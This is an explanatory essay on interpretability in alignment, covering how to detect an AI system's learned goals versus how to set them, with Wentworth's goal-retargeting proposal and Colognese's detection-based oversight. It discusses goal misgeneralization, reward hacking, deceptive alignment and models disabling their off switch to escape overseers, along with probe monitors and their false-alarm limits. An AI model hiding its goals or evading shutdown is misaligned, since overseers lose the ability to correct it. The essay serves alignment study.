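# Detecting an AI system's learned goals versus setting them: two roles for interpretability in alignment

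## What it means to detect a goal and what it means to set one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because developers don't write those goals directly into a modern system's code. They design a training process, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

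Interpretability could help with alignment in two ways. Detecting a goal means establishing that a model has a certain goal by examining its internals, without changing the model. Setting a goal means changing a model so that a chosen goal governs its behaviour, including in new situations and after further training.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next, and a large language model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for each token. Each layer reads that vector and adds another vector to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods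 that act on model internals, calls this additive structure critical for interpretability because it lets a researcher split the model's prediction into the contributions of individual components. In the formulas below, h is one such vector of activations.

Training fixes the weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example, and the training algorithm repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

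θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of weights, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is how the loss changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that earn more reward more likely. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to an already trained model with a new and usually smaller set of examples.

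The update rule adjusts the weights to improve the network's score on the training examples. It contains no term for what the network is trying to do, and several quite different internal arrangements can score equally well on those examples.

### How a model can learn the wrong goal

A learned goal is whatever inside a trained model systematically selects its actions because of the outcomes they lead to. Many papers call this an "objective."

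Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a model. The resulting model may itself search through possible actions or plans and score them against some internal standard, called the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what the programmers want, and the inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A developer can therefore write a flawless reward and still get a model that pursues something else. This definition of a mesa-objective requires explicit search, so it is narrower than "learned goal" as defined above, and Hubinger and colleagues grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a model to have a coherent goal.

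*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives a simple example from a video game. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still got through the level competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same score in training, and the agents learned the one that was apparently easier to learn. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more ordinary failure in which an agent in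 a new setting does nothing sensible.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with it anywhere. But this fix requires someone to think of moving the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the problem more generally. The risk is greatest when the true goal and a proxy for it call for different behaviour on almost no training levels but on almost all deployment levels.

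The same thing happens in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on questions where the right answer was always option A. Every training example was factually correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position. The habit carried over to kinds of data they had never trained on, and further training on unbiased questions reversed it only unevenly.

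A model's behaviour does not always show which goal it has. The CoinRun agents' run to the end of the level fits both "move right" and "go to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal other than the base objective but represents the base objective well enough to pursue it during training as a means to its own goal. Good behaviour in training would then be very weak evidence of how the model would behave later. This possibility is a large part of the reason for examining a model's internals.

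### Reading and changing the internals

The simplest instrument for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from them:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for deception, a researcher runs the model on examples labelled honest or deceptive, records h for each one, and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the score separates the two groups. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into live safety monitors, which need little extra compute because they reuse numbers the model already computes.

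Steering changes the activations while the model runs. *AxBench* (2025) defines it as intervening on a model's activations, usually by adding a fixed vector, in order to control what the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction that represents a concept, and α sets how far the activations are moved along it. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that bring out a behaviour, then subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. This relies on the concept corresponding to a direction in activation space, which is true of many concepts but probably not all.

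Ablation removes something from the computation. It can mean setting a component's output to zero or to its average value. When the thing to remove is a direction, ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along it, its projection on v:

h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v))v

For example, let h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), and take a probe with w = v and b = −2. Its score is σ(1), about 0.73. Steering with α = 2 gives h′ = (5, 4) and a score of 0.95, while ablating v gives h′ = (0, 4) and a score of 0.12. Both interventions change the probe's score, but the only way to find out whether they also change the model's behaviour is to run the altered model.

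Even a clean subtraction can break the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) studies the direction associated with a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Ablating such a direction removes all the information about the concept that a linear probe could read, but the remaining vector may be meaningless, and one of the models in that study produced nonsense as a result.

Steering and ablation, when applied to activations, last only as long as somebody keeps applying them. A weight edit is a targeted and lasting change to the weights, computed for the purpose instead of reached by ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues write the general form for localized changes to weights as

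θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where Δθ is the change and M is a mask that confines it to selected parts of the network (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). The editor chooses Δθ to make one loss small, for the behaviour that should change, together with another loss that penalises disturbance to everything else. Ordinary fine-tuning also alters the weights, but it needs only examples of the desired behaviour and no knowledge of where in the network that behaviour arises.

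All of these methods need a target inside the model, and individual neurons are poor targets because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large learned dictionary. Many features match recognisable concepts, so a researcher can read them or use them to steer the model, although the approximation loses some of the information the model uses.

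### What each role requires

Detection and setting draw on overlapping tools but make different demands.

| Role | Requirement | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A signal that reliably accompanies the goal | The reading follows something else, such as the topic of the prompt |
| Detecting | Wide coverage | The model has a bad goal for which nobody built a detector |
| Detecting | A tolerable error rate | Bad goals slip through, or false alarms bury the true ones |
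| Setting | Localization of what actually drives behaviour | The edit changes a bystander, and the model acts as before |
| Setting | A correct target in the model's own terms | The model pursues a near neighbour of the intended goal |
| Setting | Durability, with little collateral damage | Later training undoes the edit, or other abilities suffer |

An internal signal can be useful for detection even if it causes nothing. Causal evidence would show that changing the signal changes the behaviour, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that correlation between the two can be enough to raise a flag. In their example, a method that cannot distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it flags both, so it still helps to catch the mechanisms.

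Coverage is harder to achieve. A probe needs labelled data, so it can find only a concept that someone has already defined fairly precisely. Even a single concept may need more than one probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for sabotage and deception, notes that most earlier work trained simple probes on a fairly narrow class of deception, while newer results suggest that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

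Even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms in deployment, where dangerous cases may be rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches all of those but also misfires on 1% of the rest. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for every true one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the related point that a monitor can reach an AUC of 0.998 without having identified malicious content as such. AUC measures how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so a perfect score is 1.

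To measure any of this, researchers need cases where they know the answer. In alignment research, a model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so that others can test methods of detecting and repairing it. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any network that many researchers study in depth.) In an alignment audit, people or AI agents investigate a model for hidden goals or behaviours without knowing in advance what they are looking for. Developers who have a working detector can keep it out of training, as a held-out test, so that its readings remain independent evidence about the model. Or they can train on internals, which means letting measurements of the activations, or changes to them, influence how the model learns.

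Setting a goal starts with localization, or finding the parts of a network that carry a given fact, behaviour or goal. Zhang and colleagues rate localized changes to weights as stronger and more persistent than steering or ablation, but only if the editor has picked the right place. Otherwise the change may fall short, produce brittle side effects or push the behaviour into another part of the network. Sharkey and colleagues add that editing a capability or knowledge is harder than deleting it, and that either may be part of large, overlapping mechanisms with no clear boundaries.

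The target is the goal one wants the model to have, expressed in a form that an editing method can use. An English description is not enough, because steering needs a direction in the activations and a weight edit needs a loss that picks out the right behaviour. If a model's closest equivalent of "honest" is closer to "sounds honest to the listener", an edit that successfully targets that concept would still install the wrong goal. The same problem applies to the most ambitious form of goal setting, which would find the search process inside a model and replace only the target it searches for.

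Durability is how well an edit survives rephrased prompts, new situations, further training and the model's own reasoning. Steering usually has low durability. Zhang and colleagues describe it as transient, sensitive to prompt wording, and more prone to side effects when the chosen direction is entangled with other concepts.

A developer might meet the three requirements for detecting a goal years before it meets those for setting one, if it ever does. Until then, it could learn that a model had a bad goal, but would have to respond by ordinary means, such as retraining the model or not releasing it. How much of the alignment problem would that solve?

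## The case for writing the intended goal in directly

A developer who finds a bad goal and can only retrain the model has to hope that training goes better the second time. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed a more direct approach, "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed people describing an elaborate alignment scheme and then adding that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. With tools that good, he argued, developers wouldn't need the elaborate scheme, because they could find where the goal enters the model's planning and put a different goal there.

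### The proposal

Wentworth makes two assumptions about what a capable model contains. One is a general-purpose search process, which takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it well. This is close to the mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described, with the added condition that someone could replace its goal.

The other assumption is that the model has a concept matching whatever the developers want it to pursue. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, the imitation of humans, and corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction). He relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds learning about the same environment will arrive at much the same concepts. His standard example, repeated in his latest yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), is a box of gas. The molecules collide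 chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until it wipes out almost everything an observer knew. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction, so a human, an AI and an alien would all end up describing the gas with those quantities.

Given both assumptions, the developers find the concept that corresponds to their target, find the search process, and rewire the search so that it aims at the concept. In symbols, suppose the model produces its plans as

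plan = S(G, W)

where S is the search process, W is what the model knows about the world, and G is the goal it currently has. Retargeting replaces G with a goal G′ that the developers choose:

plan = S(G′, W)

The model keeps all its knowledge and planning ability but applies them to a different goal. Wentworth claims that this completely eliminates the inner alignment problem. Training can only influence G indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, whereas retargeting sets it directly. Retargeting does not solve the outer alignment problem, since somebody still has to decide what G′ should be. Wentworth still counts it as progress because he thinks most other proposals move the hard part of alignment from one black box to another, while this one removes part of it.

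In the CoinRun example, the developers would locate the agent's representation of the coin and connect its planning to that. It wouldn't matter that "get the coin" and "move right" had earned identical rewards. But the agent would need to have a concept of the coin, and training that always put the coin by the right-hand wall created little pressure to learn one.

Wentworth also distrusts reward as a way of pointing a model at the right concept, even when the model has it. In *The Plan* (2023), he gave roughly a 10% chance that a model would learn human-like concepts and that ordinary fine-tuning on human feedback would then be enough to make it pursue the right ones. He expected the model to learn such concepts, but human raters make systematic mistakes, and a concept that predicts the ratings, mistakes included, fits the feedback better than the concept the raters had in mind. Writing the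 goal in directly would bypass the ratings.

### What Wentworth concedes

Wentworth himself corrects the word "find" in the first step. Developers probably won't find a ready-made concept that means exactly what they want, so they will have to write the target in the model's internal language of concepts, much as a translator might need a whole sentence for a word that another language lacks. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" and "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values", but he thought it would take a good deal of experimental work to find out.

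Developers may also have to retarget the model repeatedly during training, starting when its search process is only partly formed. Otherwise, a misaligned model could emerge before they changed its goal. This is considerably harder than retargeting a finished network once, because the tools must identify the search process and the concepts available to it while both are still changing.

His most serious reservation was that the method was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming such a system at almost the right target could be fatal. Ideally, small errors in the target would do only limited harm. The target would also have to remain valid as the model's understanding of the world changes, since a goal defined in one set of concepts may stop making sense when the model replaces them with better ones.

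How wrong does "almost right" have to be? *The Plan* gives a useful answer in its 2023 edition. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is by the developers' lights, and G′(x) how highly the installed goal scores it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, for any outcome at all. If x̂ is the outcome that maximises G′ and x* is the one that maximises U, then

U(x̂) ≥ G′(x̂) − ε ≥ G′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

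so the model's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available. A uniformly small error does little harm. The dangerous case is a goal that agrees with U in familiar situations and departs from it badly somewhere else, because a powerful search for high scores tends to head for exactly that region. Wentworth's illustration is the Soviet nail factory that turns out useless tacks when the planners count nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they weigh them. The practical consequence is uncomfortable, since developers who tested an edited model on ordinary tasks would be testing it where G′ and U agree.

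Wentworth also considers what follows if his assumptions are false. If networks lack human-like concepts, he argues, interpretability in general may fail, along with many rival schemes that depend on it. If they lack a retargetable search process, they may not be very dangerous. The argument about concepts is fairly strong, but the one about search holds only if dangerous intelligence requires that kind of search. If it doesn't, retargeting could fail on a dangerous model.

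### Setting a concept's value by hand

Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that programmers could build search into a system, so the method doesn't depend on search emerging by accident. Byrnes studies the safety of "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a future system that learns and thinks on principles similar to the human brain's. He expects such a system to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which it would learn a model of the world, imagine possible plans, and use a value function to score how appealing each one is.

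In that design the developers know where goals enter, because they wrote that part of the code. What they lack is a key to the learned world model, which is a vast collection of unlabelled concepts. Byrnes's proposal is to find the relevant concepts there and set their value by hand to very high, very low or neutral. As a simplified picture, let the appeal of a plan be

V(plan) = Σ vᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is how strongly concept i figures in the plan and vᵢ is the value attached to that concept. Ordinary learning would adjust every vᵢ from experience. Byrnes would overwrite some of them.

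Byrnes developed this idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), with "human flourishing" as the concept to be valued. One worry is that the system might alter itself to believe falsely that humans were flourishing. Byrnes replies that it would judge that plan by its present values and find it unattractive. Similarly, someone who loves the moon and hears of a plot to blow it up wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide to call that the moon. One commenter answered that people do this sort of thing all the time, as when they say they value peace and harmony but make lasting peace less likely by avoiding every difficult conversation. The objection has some force, because an agent can sincerely protect a shallow version of a value if that is the version its value function responds to.

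A harder problem is telling whether a pattern of activations means "human flourishing", "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or that person saying them in a YouTube video, because all three would be active together in much of the data. Byrnes listed related open problems in his comment on Wentworth's proposal: which values to attach to which concepts, what happens when a system encounters cases its concepts never covered before, and how to get safely through the period before a young system has learned the concepts it is supposed to value. He added that a system's own intentions may be especially hard to read, because researchers can't identify them just by showing the system an input and watching which neurons respond.

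Byrnes has since cautioned against relying on interpretability for systems of this kind. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he writes that some entries in the world model may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of half-conscious habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if careful study could explain any one entry, there would be millions to study. The system would also keep learning as it ran, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to inspect it again, while a less careful competitor would not. He still supports interpretability as one component of a plan. Continual learning is a particular problem for a value set by hand, because the concept it was attached to may have changed meaning a month later.

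### Do the heuristics follow the goal?

The most probing criticism of Wentworth's proposal came from Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who doubted that the important systems would contain a retargetable search process at all. To say they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, he argued, and nobody knows enough about that to be confident of it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the intelligence lies in whatever produced those plans. If they came from heuristics (rules of thumb that cut a search short) shaped by the old goal, changing the standard by which the model picks among them may achieve little.

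Mark Xu, another commenter, gave the argument its best example. Stockfish is a leading chess engine. It looks ahead through possible moves, which is a kind of search, and it speeds this up with highly specialised heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Suppose someone changes its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible. (Xu's wording was the largest number of pawns it ever has, which every player achieves before the first move. Keeping as many as possible is the more interesting version.)

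Suppose each position offers about 30 legal moves and the engine looks ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves. A full search would cover 30^10 sequences, about 590 trillion. If heuristics narrow each step to three moves, the engine has to consider only 3^10, or about 59,000. But the heuristics keep the three moves most likely to win the game. A move that guards a pawn but gives up a promising attack might rank tenth, and the engine would then discard it before applying the new goal. Stockfish's table of solved endgames doesn't help either, because it records how to win them.

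Whoever retargets the engine can therefore either leave the old heuristics in place and get an engine that aims for pawns but mostly considers ways to win, or remove them and get one that is too slow to be useful. Xu thought that building new heuristics would probably take a separate learning process, and that equally good ones may not exist for the new goal. He drew the same conclusion about human values. A model might have the concept of human values but still be poor at predicting how its actions would affect them in the long run, because nothing in its training had made it good at that.

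Wentworth thought that Shah was picturing search as trial and error. Many search algorithms use heuristics and can still take a new goal, because they generate the heuristics as they go. A* search, a standard method of finding routes, is an example. At each step it explores the point n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance already travelled and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. To get the estimate in a maze, one can relax a constraint by pretending the walls aren't there. What remains is the straight-line distance to the exit:

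h(n) = √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²)

Here (x, y) is the current position and (x₀, y₀) is the exit. If the exit moves, the algorithm still works with the new coordinates. Wentworth expected trained models to contain general methods like this one for producing heuristics, along with heuristics that depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, knowing where the dead ends are helps a traveller reach almost anywhere in the maze.

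The maze shows that a search can be both guided and retargetable, but not that heuristics produced this way are nearly as powerful as those that training has fitted to a single goal. Xu's argument was about this difference in power. He thought specialised heuristics multiply a system's speed, as a good sorting algorithm does compared with shuffling a list at random until it is in order. Wentworth largely accepted that most tasks favour specialisation, but he replied that a highly specialised system would not be an AGI, and that most of the catastrophic risk comes from AGI.

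This seems right but incomplete. Stockfish has only ever had one goal, so there was no reason to keep that goal separate from the rest of its design, but there is a reason to do so in a system trained on thousands of tasks. Xu pointed out, however, that even general intelligences are uneven. Humans can pursue almost any goal but are far better at some than others, and training is likely to make AI systems best at goals whose success is easy to measure, which excludes human values. An edited system might therefore pursue human values competently and still lose to unedited rivals. One commenter was less worried, arguing that developers with tools this good could probably retarget every relevant system, and that an inefficient pursuit of human values would then be good enough.

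### Is there a single place to put a goal?

Shah also asked which part of the system Wentworth meant to change. If a model uses search as a subroutine, some other part must determine what to search for, and alignment seems to matter there. Wentworth answered that search is recursive. A planner asked to ship books abroad by Christmas will break the task into smaller problems, such as finding a courier and then comparing prices, and use the same search process for each. He argued that developers should change only the outermost call, the goal that all the others serve. If they changed every call, the planner could no longer look for a courier.

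Shah granted that a trained model could plausibly have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected real systems to rely much more on habits suited to their training than on search. He also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, although the retargeted human would pursue one goal more single-mindedly than any normal human does.

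Commenters returned to this question under the 2025 edition of *The Plan*. One argued that a mind's values are spread messily throughout it, so changing them precisely might be as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. Another replied, from introspection, that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had a quite different goal, and that the plans they come up with are not much worse than their real ones. This commenter concluded that at least some planning ability must be independent of what people actually want.

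The critic accepted this for periods of about ten minutes, but doubted that a small edit could make someone alone on a well-stocked island for fifty years spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would wonder why they were working on it. An editor could try to remove the tendency to ask such questions, but it is difficult to separate from the open-ended habit of asking what is worth working on next, which solving a hard problem requires. A chatbot that takes on a new task with every prompt shows that goals can be changed for short periods, but Wentworth's proposal needs the change to last over periods more like the fifty years on the island.

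### What evidence could settle

Most of these disagreements are empirical. Researchers could in principle discover whether large networks contain a general-purpose search process, whether it has one outermost goal, and how far the networks' heuristics depend on that goal. They had made little progress when the debate began. *Searching for Search* (2022) said that researchers had very little idea what kind of algorithms to expect neural networks to learn, and that even the meaning of "search" was unclear beyond the familiar examples. Attempts to redirect small game-playing agents bear on these questions, although such agents are much simpler than the systems Wentworth had in mind.

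The assumption about concepts is also empirical, and the gas example may make it look more plausible than it is, because energy is a natural way for any observer to describe a gas. A commenter on the 2025 edition argued that ideas like love and humour depend on how human minds are built, and that an AI built differently might find them no more natural than an arbitrary grouping. Copying today's human concepts into the AI would also not settle how those values should develop as it learned more. These objections are stronger against "human values" as a target than against "what the user intends", which Wentworth already preferred for its expressibility.

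Wentworth's 2023 version of the plan still has researchers look through a model's concepts for a good target and then retarget the search. He presents this as the middle case among the futures that go well. He thought the existing tools were inadequate. Methods that edit single facts in a network don't work very robustly, he wrote, because researchers pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the activations, and assume that the network uses the same unit. He now regards translation between a network's concepts and human ones as the main bottleneck. He was still "assuming" that retargetable search will generally appear.

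At the end of 2025, Wentworth's goal and the main bottleneck were unchanged. He reported some mathematical progress on which features of the world make natural concepts, but described the other half of the problem, how networks represent those concepts internally, as much more open. By his account, then, the first of the three steps still needed basic theory more than three years after he proposed it.

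### Tools that only half work

That delay strengthens Shah's other objection, which concerns what developers can do with imperfect tools. He compared retargeting with debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Suppose interpretability can show only whether certain neurons are active. A debater could still use this to tell the judge that its opponent is thinking about synthesising pathogens, and better tools would make the debate more informative. Retargeting doesn't benefit from partial knowledge. Developers who have found the concept but not the search have nowhere to write it, and those who have found the search but misread the concept may install a wrong goal without being able to tell.

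Wentworth agreed that this was one of the cruxes of their disagreement, along with whether models would contain retargetable search. Shah conceded that the more elaborate schemes might have only a small advantage if weak tools do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. But for someone who expects interpretability to improve gradually, a method that helps only at the end of that process is a poor one to rely on.

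A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggested a way to salvage part of its proposal. Even if Xu is right that an edited search process would keep the wrong heuristics, developers could still use their tools to see what a model was searching for. If they found the wrong target, they could adjust the training and try again until the right one appeared. They might not have to complete training each time, since the search could settle on a target well before the end. The new model would learn its heuristics along with its goal. This is slower and more expensive than rewriting the goal, but developers would only need to be able to read the goal.

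## The case that detecting bad goals is enough

Developers who can read a model's goal but can't rewrite it can still shut the model down and train again. In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation* (2023), Paul Colognese asked what they could achieve this way with an ideal detector, deliberately ignoring most practical difficulties. He concluded that the detector would prevent irreversible disasters and that selection during training could then supply good goals, so the ability to edit goals would be useful but not necessary.

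### What the overseer needs

Colognese sorts a model's possible goals by the outcomes they lead to. He calls a goal irreversibly bad if achieving it would cause an existential catastrophe or leave the overseer (whoever trains and supervises the model) without control of the model, for example because the model had disabled its off switch. Other bad goals lead to harm that the overseer can survive and correct. He defines an aligned model as one that never succeeds in pursuing an irreversibly bad goal and that pursues good goals with only rare lapses. He allows these lapses partly because the overseer may need to observe some bad goals to train them away.

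To rule out irreversible outcomes, the overseer has to detect every goal of every model that training produces, including goals that develop after release. It also has to judge whether pursuing those goals would turn out well, badly or irreversibly badly, and be able to shut the model down in time. Colognese assumes that a model can't escape its overseer's control without first having escape as a goal, and argues that the overseer can step in between the model forming that goal and achieving it. Losing the off switch counts as irreversibly bad, so the same procedure protects the switch, at least against the model itself.

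An overseer could meet this standard by switching off every model, so Colognese adds two ways to produce models with good goals. With "objective writing", the overseer writes goals directly into the model and deletes unwanted ones. With "objective selection pressure", the overseer needs only a training process that can favour models with good goals. If a model later develops a bad goal in deployment, the overseer shuts it down and retrains it, using examples from the situations the model met there.

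The CoinRun agents show how selection pressure could work. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely stopped them from ignoring it, but someone had to think of doing that. If a detector had shown that the agents' choices did not depend on where the coin was, the developers would have known to vary its position, and they would not have had to edit the network.

Colognese describes Wentworth's retargeting proposal as one possible way to implement his own. If a model has a slot where the goal enters its search process, the overseer can monitor that slot without writing to it.

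The drawback is that the overseer can never stop monitoring the model. To stop, it would need a way to verify that a model with good goals today will keep them, which reading the model's present goal would not provide. Colognese calls this capability "future objective guarantees" and thinks that anyone who wants to build an AI that acts without human oversight will eventually need it.

### Is there a goal to read?

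Colognese doubted that his assumptions held as stated. The most basic one is that a model represents its goal internally before acting on it. His follow-up, *Internal target information for AI oversight*, argues that an agent must use some information about its target to choose actions that lead to it, because otherwise it couldn't tell those actions from any others. For example, even a thermostat contains the temperature it is set to.

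Colognese and Arun Jose, in *High-level interpretability* (2023), looked for such information in small networks that steer a mouse through a maze. They compared a network that seeks cheese with one that heads for the top-right corner and one with random weights. Probes read the cheese's location better from the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from the same layers of the other two. When the maze also contained a red gem, the cheese-seeking network kept track of the cheese and the mouse, but its later layers held about as much information about the gem as a random network's.

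Colognese and Jose turned this into a simple detector. It compares the probe scores for the cheese and the gem, and the overseer shuts the network down if the gem scores higher. The detector worked on this example, but it has severe limits. The overseer has to know the candidate goals beforehand. The scores can't distinguish a network that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to represent its location. The detector also can't find the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all the networks represent the corner's location. They presented these experiments as exploratory.

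Larger systems provide some evidence that an agent's plan can be read before the agent acts on it, as Colognese's argument requires. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied probes to the activations of a language model moving through a grid. The probes recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and several steps of the planned route. Activations from before the model reasoned about its move held longer plans, while those from afterwards were more about the next step. But the researchers had set the goal themselves and knew what to probe for. An overseer looking for an unintended goal wouldn't have set that goal and wouldn't know what to probe for.

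*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects the assumption, arguing that goals are "not directly encoded" because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier failed. This is a good reason not to expect one signature for each goal, but it is weak evidence about planning agents. The networks were linear classifiers that sorted artificial data points, so they had no plans to represent, and the researchers gave the separate classifier raw weights instead of activations.

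Even a real goal may not be stored as a readable description. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents*, another of Colognese's follow-ups, considers an agent whose target is implicit in an internal function that assigns values to possible states of the world. To discover the agent's goal, the overseer might have to feed many imagined states into that function and see which score highly. That would require tools almost as advanced as those Wentworth's proposal requires, since the overseer has to find the function and supply inputs in the form the model uses internally.

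### Reading it in time, and understanding it

Colognese also assumes that an overseer can detect a deceptive goal before the model conceals it. A capable deceptive model might make its goals opaque to interpretability tools, so he proposes catching the goal of deceiving the overseer while it is still forming. This requires checking throughout training, and an overseer who misses the early stage may not get a second chance.

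The overseer must then judge the goals it has detected. A goal might take a form that is hard to translate into human terms, or it might be readable but leave out something the overseer needs to know. Colognese imagines an overseer who uses a predictive model to see where a goal leads and gets a video of happy humans. The video doesn't show that someone has forced them to look happy. He suggests a more modest policy, under which the overseer permits only goals simple enough to evaluate and shuts down any model that starts to pursue another kind. This makes goals easier to judge but no easier to detect, because the overseer must still find every goal to know whether any is too complex for it to evaluate.

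A commenter on Colognese's post called all this "building a castle in the air" and wanted him to break the assumed abilities into smaller pieces that researchers could test. Colognese partly agreed. He wrote that pessimism was warranted, and he had meant the post to motivate more concrete work.

### Scan, treat and scan again

Evan R. Murphy had considered a similar ability in 2022, as one of seven best-case scenarios for interpretability research. In his scenario, researchers can tell whether a model is a mesa-optimizer and, if it is, identify its exact goal. A weaker version reveals only the goal that the model pursues for its own sake. A stronger version also reveals its intermediate goals and, if the model uses heuristics instead of search, what those heuristics are. The stronger version would still work if Shah is right that important systems will rely mostly on heuristics.

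Murphy thought either version would catch most kinds of inner misalignment. The exception was a model that had the intended goal only because of a mistake or a gap in its knowledge. It would pass inspection and then change its goal when it learned more. He also saw that reading a model's goals doesn't give it good ones, so developers might keep training and discarding models without ever getting one that passed.

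The best-known version of this idea is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI scanner, to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment is working. The treatment is ordinary alignment training, so Amodei's plan, like Colognese's, needs detection and selection pressure but no direct editing.

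The scan was still some way off when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Colognese's overseer needs the scan from the first dangerous model onwards, so it would be of little use if it arrived later.

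*Is Interpretability All We Need?* makes a more modest proposal. A language model can play many characters, and it's very hard to train it never to play a bad one, so developers would add a detector for traits such as supervillainy. They could ignore a warning while the model was writing a superhero comic, but if one appeared while it was helping to plan a disarmament conference, they would discard the text and generate it again. This costs much less than discarding a model, but someone or something has to decide which warnings matter. If a person decides, the system can't work faster or more cheaply than a human.

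### How much a filter can do

Colognese's detector never misses, but a real one would. Suppose that developers train a model, test it for a bad goal, discard it if the detector raises an alarm, and start again until a model passes. Let b be the share of training runs that yield a bad goal, m the share of bad goals that the detector misses, and f the share of good models that set off a false alarm. The share of all runs that pass is

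A = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

so a fraction bm/A of the accepted models are bad, and each accepted model takes 1/A runs on average. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from measurements. They all assume a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Runs that yield a bad goal | Bad goals missed | Accepted models that are bad | Runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 10% | 67% | 7.0 |
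| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 11.6% | 1.2 |

A detector that catches 90% of bad goals is very useful if training usually works. It reduces the share of bad models from one in five to about one in forty, with less than a third more training. But if training almost always fails, the same detector leaves developers with a model that is more likely bad than good, after seven training runs.

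The odds show why:

(good : bad after the test) = (good : bad before the test) × (1 − f)/m

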